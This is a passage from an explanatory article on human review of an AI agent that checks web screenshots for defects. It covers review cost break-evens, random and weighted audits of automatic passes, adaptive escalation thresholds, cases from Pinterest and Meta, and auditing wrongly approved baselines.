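| 100% | 4 | $4,000 |
| 80% | 11 | $6,900 |
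| 70% | 15 | $8,300 |
| 50% | 22 | $11,200 |
| 13.6% | 35 | $16,400 |
| 5% | 38 | $17,700 |
| No checking at all | 40 | $16,000 |

At 13.6%, the reviews would cost the shop $2,400 and prevent less than $2,000 of damage, so shipping everything unchecked would be cheaper. The 13.6% figure comes from testers approving commands, not people comparing screenshots, and the experiments on images suggest that attentive reviewers do far better. But the shop shouldn't assume its reviewers are attentive, particularly late in a long session.

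Reviewing the 600 pages pays for itself only if reviewers catch more than one in six defects. If they also reject 5% of the good pages, these mistakes add about $1,130 to the cost, and reviewers must catch nearly one in four defects to break even.

Reviewers who miss more defects should also get fewer screenshots. Reviewing the 200 most doubtful screenshots, which hold 26 defects, is worth the cost if reviewers catch at least 8% of them. For the next 400, which hold ten defects, they would have to catch 40%. A shop whose reviewers caught only 13.6% should send them just the 200, and even then it would save only about $600 a week compared with no checking. It would do better to spend the money on rules that a program can apply, or on finding out why its reviewers miss so much.

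The shop could measure its own reviewers' detection rate, rather than rely on a figure from elsewhere, by adding pages with planted faults to their queue. If reviewers found 160 of 200 planted faults in a week, their true detection rate for faults of that kind would probably be between 74% and 85%.

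## Auditing passed cases and adjusting the threshold over time

The web shop's reviewers see only the 600 screenshots that the agent escalates, so they learn how many of those pages are defective but not how many of the 1,400 that it passed. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes this as the selective labels problem, in which the data for evaluating a decision system come from the same system that people want to improve. A bank, for example, learns about repayment only from people it has lent to. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples in medical testing, hiring and content moderation.

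Suppose an update makes the shop's agent more confident, so it escalates 200 screenshots a week instead of 600. The automatic passes now contain 14 defects instead of 4, which costs the shop another $4,000 a week. The update still looks like a success because review costs fall from $2,400 to $800, the queue gets shorter, and reviewers report fewer defects.

Complaints are a poor substitute for checking passed cases. A shopper who can't read a price may leave without complaining. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. That share correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports.

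### A random audit of automatic passes

People have to review a random sample of the agent's passes to find out what it wrongly passes. If a share p of the passes is defective, the chance of finding no defect in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a defect rate of 1%, 300 audits would find no defects only about 5% of the time. So if 300 audits find none, the shop can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes with no defects found, the limit is roughly 3/n.

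A clean audit is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the true defect rate is 0.5%, 300 audits still have a 22% chance of finding nothing, and finding three defects takes 600 audits on average. At the shop's rate of 0.29%, finding three takes 1,050.

The shop could audit 50 passes a week for $200 and reach 300 in six weeks. Those 50 would contain a defect about one week in seven, and catching it before release would save $400, so the audit's net cost is about $143 a week. A program should pick the pages and mix them unmarked into the ordinary review queue, because reviewers may look less carefully at pages they know the agent has passed.

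Reviewers' mistakes affect the result in both directions. If they catch 80% of defects, a clean audit of 300 puts the limit at 1.25% instead of 1%. False alarms can do more damage, because so few of the passes are defective. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction for both kinds of mistake:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f),

where r is the reviewers' recall and f their false alarm rate. With r at 80% and f at 1%, an audit at the shop would report a defect rate of 1.23% when the true rate was 0.29%. In a small audit the corrected figure can even come out negative. It is simpler to have a second person confirm each reported defect, since 300 audits would produce only about four reports.

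### Auditing doubtful passes more often

In a random audit, reviewers spend most of their time on pages that are almost certainly fine. Suppose the 400 most doubtful of the 1,400 passes contain three defects and the other 1,000 contain one. The shop can audit a larger share of the doubtful passes, then correct for this by counting each defect found as 1 divided by the chance that its page was audited. If it audits 20% of the doubtful passes and 6% of the rest, each defect found counts as five in the first group and about 17 in the second.

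The table compares three ways to allocate 140 audits a week. The true number of defects is four a week, and the last column gives the typical error in the estimate of that number after 12 weeks.

| Doubtful passes audited | Other passes audited | Defects found per week | Typical error after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 400 | 100 of 1,000 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 80 of 400 | 60 of 1,000 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
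| 130 of 400 | 10 of 1,000 | 0.99 | 3.0 |

An evenly spread audit would need about 177 pages to match the precision of the middle row, so the weighting saves 37 reviews a week, or $148. The audit in the bottom row finds the most defects but gives the worst estimate, because a single defect among the ten confident passes would count as 100. The right weighting therefore depends on whether a shop wants to catch defects or measure them.

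Pinterest weights its sample by views and by a risk score, and adds a small constant so that every item has some chance of being selected. At the same sample size, this finds 6 to 11 times as many violations as weighting by views alone. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderate weighting by risk made the margin of error 46% narrower, but with very strong weighting the margin was 2.9 times as wide as with moderate weighting.

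Checking suspicious groups more heavily can inflate the measured error rate unless the results are weighted by group size. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) reports a blind check of 90 of a cybersecurity benchmark's 1,400 labels, with extra checks on suspicious groups. Reviewers found two wrong labels, or 2.2%. Both were among the 25 they checked in a group of 149 tasks, so the corrected rate was (149/1,400) × (2/25), or 0.85%. The paper doesn't treat this as an upper limit, because the groups with no errors in the sample may still contain some.

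### Letting audits move the threshold

In a method from Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, audit results adjust the threshold automatically. A person reviews every case below a confidence threshold and spot-checks the others with a small probability. Each error that a review finds moves the threshold by

η × (1 − π − α) / π,

where π is the chance that the case would be reviewed, α is the share of errors that may escape review, and η sets the size of the steps. Suppose α is 10% and the spot-check rate is 5%. An error found below the threshold has π = 1 and lowers the threshold by 0.1η, while an error found in a spot check raises it by 17η. The two balance when about one error in ten escapes.

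This works without calibrated confidence scores, even if the agent changes over time. In tests on screening chatbot responses for safety, where 21% to 30% of the automated decisions were wrong, the share of errors that went uncaught stayed close to the target.

The method would be slow at the web shop, where errors are rare. It guarantees that the gap between the actual share and the target is at most (1/η + 1/γ)/n, where γ is the spot-check rate and n the number of errors so far. With η at 0.01 and 40 defects a week, the shop would need 60 weeks to guarantee a gap of at most five percentage points, even though one spot-check error would move the threshold by 17 points. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may be weak when errors are rare, and they assume that reviewers are always right. The shop would do better to adjust its threshold by hand every month or two, once it has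 enough audits to justify a change.

### Figures to track

The shop needs to read its figures together, because each can improve for a bad reason. The table is based on the assumption that one full-time reviewer receives 600 escalations a week and catches 80% of defects.

| Figure | Usual value | What a rise may mean | What a fall may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects among automatic passes, estimated from audits | 4 a week | The agent or the pages have changed | Better checking, or less careful audits |
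| Escalation rate | 30% | Unstable screenshots, a redesign or a less confident agent | A better agent, or an overconfident one |
| Escalations in which the reviewer changes the verdict | 5% | More defects, or a doubt score that ranks better | Needless escalations, or careless reviews |
| Average wait for a review | 9 minutes | Too few reviewers, or cases arriving in bursts | Fewer cases, or rushed reviews |
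| Seeded defects that reviewers catch | 80% | More attention, or seeds that reviewers have learned to recognise | Fatigue, or harder seeds |

Small audits make weekly changes hard to interpret. With 50 audits a week, the shop will find at least one defect in 13% of weeks even if nothing has changed, but two or more in less than 1%, so only weeks with at least two defects are worth investigating. Pinterest can detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5%, but it labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day in each policy area to do so.

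### Three patterns and their causes

**Reviewers approve almost everything.** Suppose they change the agent's verdict on only 5 of the 600 escalated pages. If they catch 80% of seeded defects, the 600 pages contain about six defects. That 1% rate is below the 1.25% at which a review is worth doing, so the shop is escalating too much. But if they catch only 14% of the seeds, the pages contain about 36 defects, and the reviewers are missing most of them. Raising the escalation threshold would be right in the first case, but it wouldn't help the reviewers catch more defects in the second.

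Another possible explanation is that the doubt score no longer ranks pages by how likely they are to be defective. If the audit finds that passed pages are defective as often as escalated ones, this is the problem, and moving the threshold won't help. Even when the score works, the shop should look at the least doubtful escalated pages rather than the average. It is fine for reviewers to approve 95% of pages if a missed defect costs as much as 100 reviews.

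Many approvals may also have a technical cause, such as late-loading images, which the shop should fix before it touches the threshold.

**Missed defects are mostly of one type.** If three of the four weekly defects among the passed pages are wrong prices, the agent probably can't tell when a price is wrong and will pass such pages confidently. Human review of all 1,400 passed pages would cost $5,600. If only 60 of them have a changed price, reviewing those would cost $240 and, at 80% detection, save about $960. A program that compares prices with the price list would be cheaper. The shop should count defect types only from the audit, because customers are more likely to complain about an overcharge than about a crooked footer.

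Suppose escalations jump from 600 to 1,500 a week after a redesign. Rerunning the agent on last month's screenshots, with last month's baselines, shows whether the agent or the site has changed. If the agent again escalates about 30%, the cause is the new design. The shop can then group the pages by how they differ. If 900 differ only by a new header, one approval covers them all, and the rest go to reviewers as usual. Raising the threshold to get the count back to 600 would let more defects through, as a fixed review budget does in any week with more defects than usual.

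When its measured rate of violations suddenly rises, Pinterest's team labels the same items again and has experts check the ones that most influence the estimate before accepting the rise as real.

### When to recalibrate

The shop has to repeat its calibration whenever it changes the agent's model, instructions or harness, redesigns the site, or replaces many baselines at once. Dobi and colleagues found that recall differed by ten percentage points or more between individual models, so they retest against expert labels at every model update. They also use a fixed model version where the provider allows it, because otherwise the provider can change the model without the team noticing.

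Before switching models, the shop can run the new agent in shadow mode, which means running it alongside the old one for a week and acting only on the old one's verdicts. If they disagree on 100 pages, reviewing those pages costs $400 and shows which agent was right more often. This review misses defects that both agents pass, so the shop should also rerun its seeded test and continue the audit. After a redesign, the shop should add seeds on the new pages, lower the threshold for escalation and audit more passes until it has new figures.

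*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes plans for a shadow trial of a model that flags risky code changes at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service. The company blocks all code changes during live events, although historically only about 5% cause incidents. The model had a precision of 92.6% and a recall of 78.8%. If 50 out of 1,000 changes were risky, it would miss about 11 of them. These figures come from past changes, so a sensible next step is to run the model during live events without acting on its predictions.

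### Widening automation one type at a time

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of how Meta widened its automation of code review. It describes RADAR, a system that approves some code changes without a human reviewer, and reports that RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them.

RADAR treats each source of changes separately. For example, a source might be a set of instructions for an AI agent to remove unused code. Before its changes can skip human review, that set needs a 60-day record with no production incidents, few reversals, few rejections by people, and a minimum number of merged changes. Sets with strong records may merge changes from the safest 50% by predicted risk, while other AI sources are limited to the safest 20%. Daily caps range from 10 to 2,000 changes. An approved change from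 an AI source waits before merging so a person can still reject it. Meta can pause a source after an incident or block it permanently.

Meta relaxed one risk threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, after which RADAR's approval rate reached 60%. Developers reversed the changes RADAR approved a third as often as other changes, and those it approved caused production incidents one fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects low-risk changes, so both rates would probably be lower even if its checks added nothing. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the assignment wasn't random, and they don't give separate incident rates for before and after Meta relaxed the threshold. Sending a random share of eligible changes to human reviewers would give a fairer comparison.

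The web shop could widen automation in a similar way:

1. Choose one defect type that the agent finds reliably in the seeded test, such as broken images. Let the agent judge these cases in shadow mode while reviewers still decide.
2. Let the agent settle a quarter of these cases alone, and audit 50 of its passes a week.
3. If 300 audited passes contain no defect of that type, let it settle the rest, and start on another type. The audit continues.
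4. Go back one step if any 300 consecutive audits contain two such defects, or as soon as one severe defect ships, such as a wrong total at checkout.

An agent with a true defect rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing the test in step 3. If it passes, it has an 80% chance of being sent back during the next 300 audits. An agent with a true defect rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of passing, and then about a 4% chance of being wrongly sent back during the next 300 audits. The shop should write down the rule for moving back before it starts, because afterwards people will feel pressure to explain each defect away.

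Returning decisions to human reviewers also requires that those reviewers still be there, which is a concern with Meta's content moderation. In March 2026, Meta (2026) promised to deploy more advanced AI only once it consistently outperformed existing methods, and to leave decisions such as appeals against disabled accounts largely to people. In an early test, the AI caught twice as much sexual solicitation as review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. In June, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that AI was handling 50% of content review tasks and that Meta wanted 90% by the end of the year. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) specifies that the target applies to certain content formats.

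Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that by November, Meta employees were telling the Guardian the change had been a mess. They described wrongful removals, particularly in languages other than English, and teams cut to between half and two thirds of their former size. Meta replied that its AI made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations.

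Both accounts could be true, since an average improvement of 13% is compatible with more mistakes in some languages, just as the shop's overall recall can be good while its recall for prices is poor. Meta also points out that users can appeal, but appeals are selective labels too. They can reveal wrongful removals when users appeal them, but not violations that the AI left up.

### Turning reviewers' answers into labels and rules

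The shop can use every reviewed page as a labelled case in its next calibration. Using only the escalated pages would distort the result, because 6% of them are defective, compared with 2% of all pages. If the shop reviews 600 escalated pages and audits 50 of the 1,400 passes at random, each audited pass should count 28 times. Gibbs and colleagues use the same kind of weighting to recalibrate confidence scores as reviews come in.

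The labels also contain the reviewers' mistakes. Pinterest tests its AI labels against the majority verdict of three people. Having three people review every page would be too expensive for the shop, but it would be reasonable for a fixed test set of a few hundred pages. Each record should include the screenshot, the baseline, the agent version and the reviewer's reason, so the shop can later find every page affected by the same mistake.

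Some of the reviewers' answers are more useful as rules. When widely viewed violations recur in Dobi and colleagues' daily samples, experts sort them into unclear policy, new threats and false detections. Unclear policies are rewritten and the AI is given new instructions, while false detections are added to the test set. The shop can test a new rule on stored pages before turning it on. If a rule against "Sale" badges covering product photos would have blocked 30 pages that reviewers approved, either the rule is too broad or the reviewers missed something, and the page owner has to decide which.

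### Wrongly approved baselines

Once a baseline with a defect is approved, later comparisons won't flag that defect, as with the checkout page that lost its delivery charge. This mistake is easy to make when several things change at once. In one case from Watanabe and colleagues, a visual test flagged an image whose proportions had changed and whose credit line had disappeared. A reviewer could approve the new proportions and overlook the missing credit.

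The audit of automatic passes won't find a defect that is already in the baseline if the page stays the same, because the agent checks only changed screenshots. If the page changes somewhere else, the comparison highlights only the new difference.

If reviewers catch 80% of defects, they approve about seven defective pages a week, and four more pass automatically. If all of these pages became baselines, the shop would have about 110 defective baselines after ten weeks, minus any that customers reported or developers happened to fix.

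The shop therefore needs a separate audit of its baselines. A person should compare a random sample of them with the tickets, the price list and the design guide instead of with earlier screenshots. The shop can sample recently approved baselines more heavily and correct the estimate for this as before. New components deserve extra attention because they have no earlier version to compare with. They accounted for 61 of the 344 visual test results that Watanabe and colleagues inspected.

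Keeping old baselines, with the approval date and approver of each, makes a defect easier to trace. If an auditor finds a checkout page without its delivery charge, the shop can look up when the charge disappeared, restore the last correct baseline and recheck other pages approved in the same batch. Until then, it should treat earlier passes for that page's delivery charge as "cannot verify", since they showed only that the page matched a faulty baseline.
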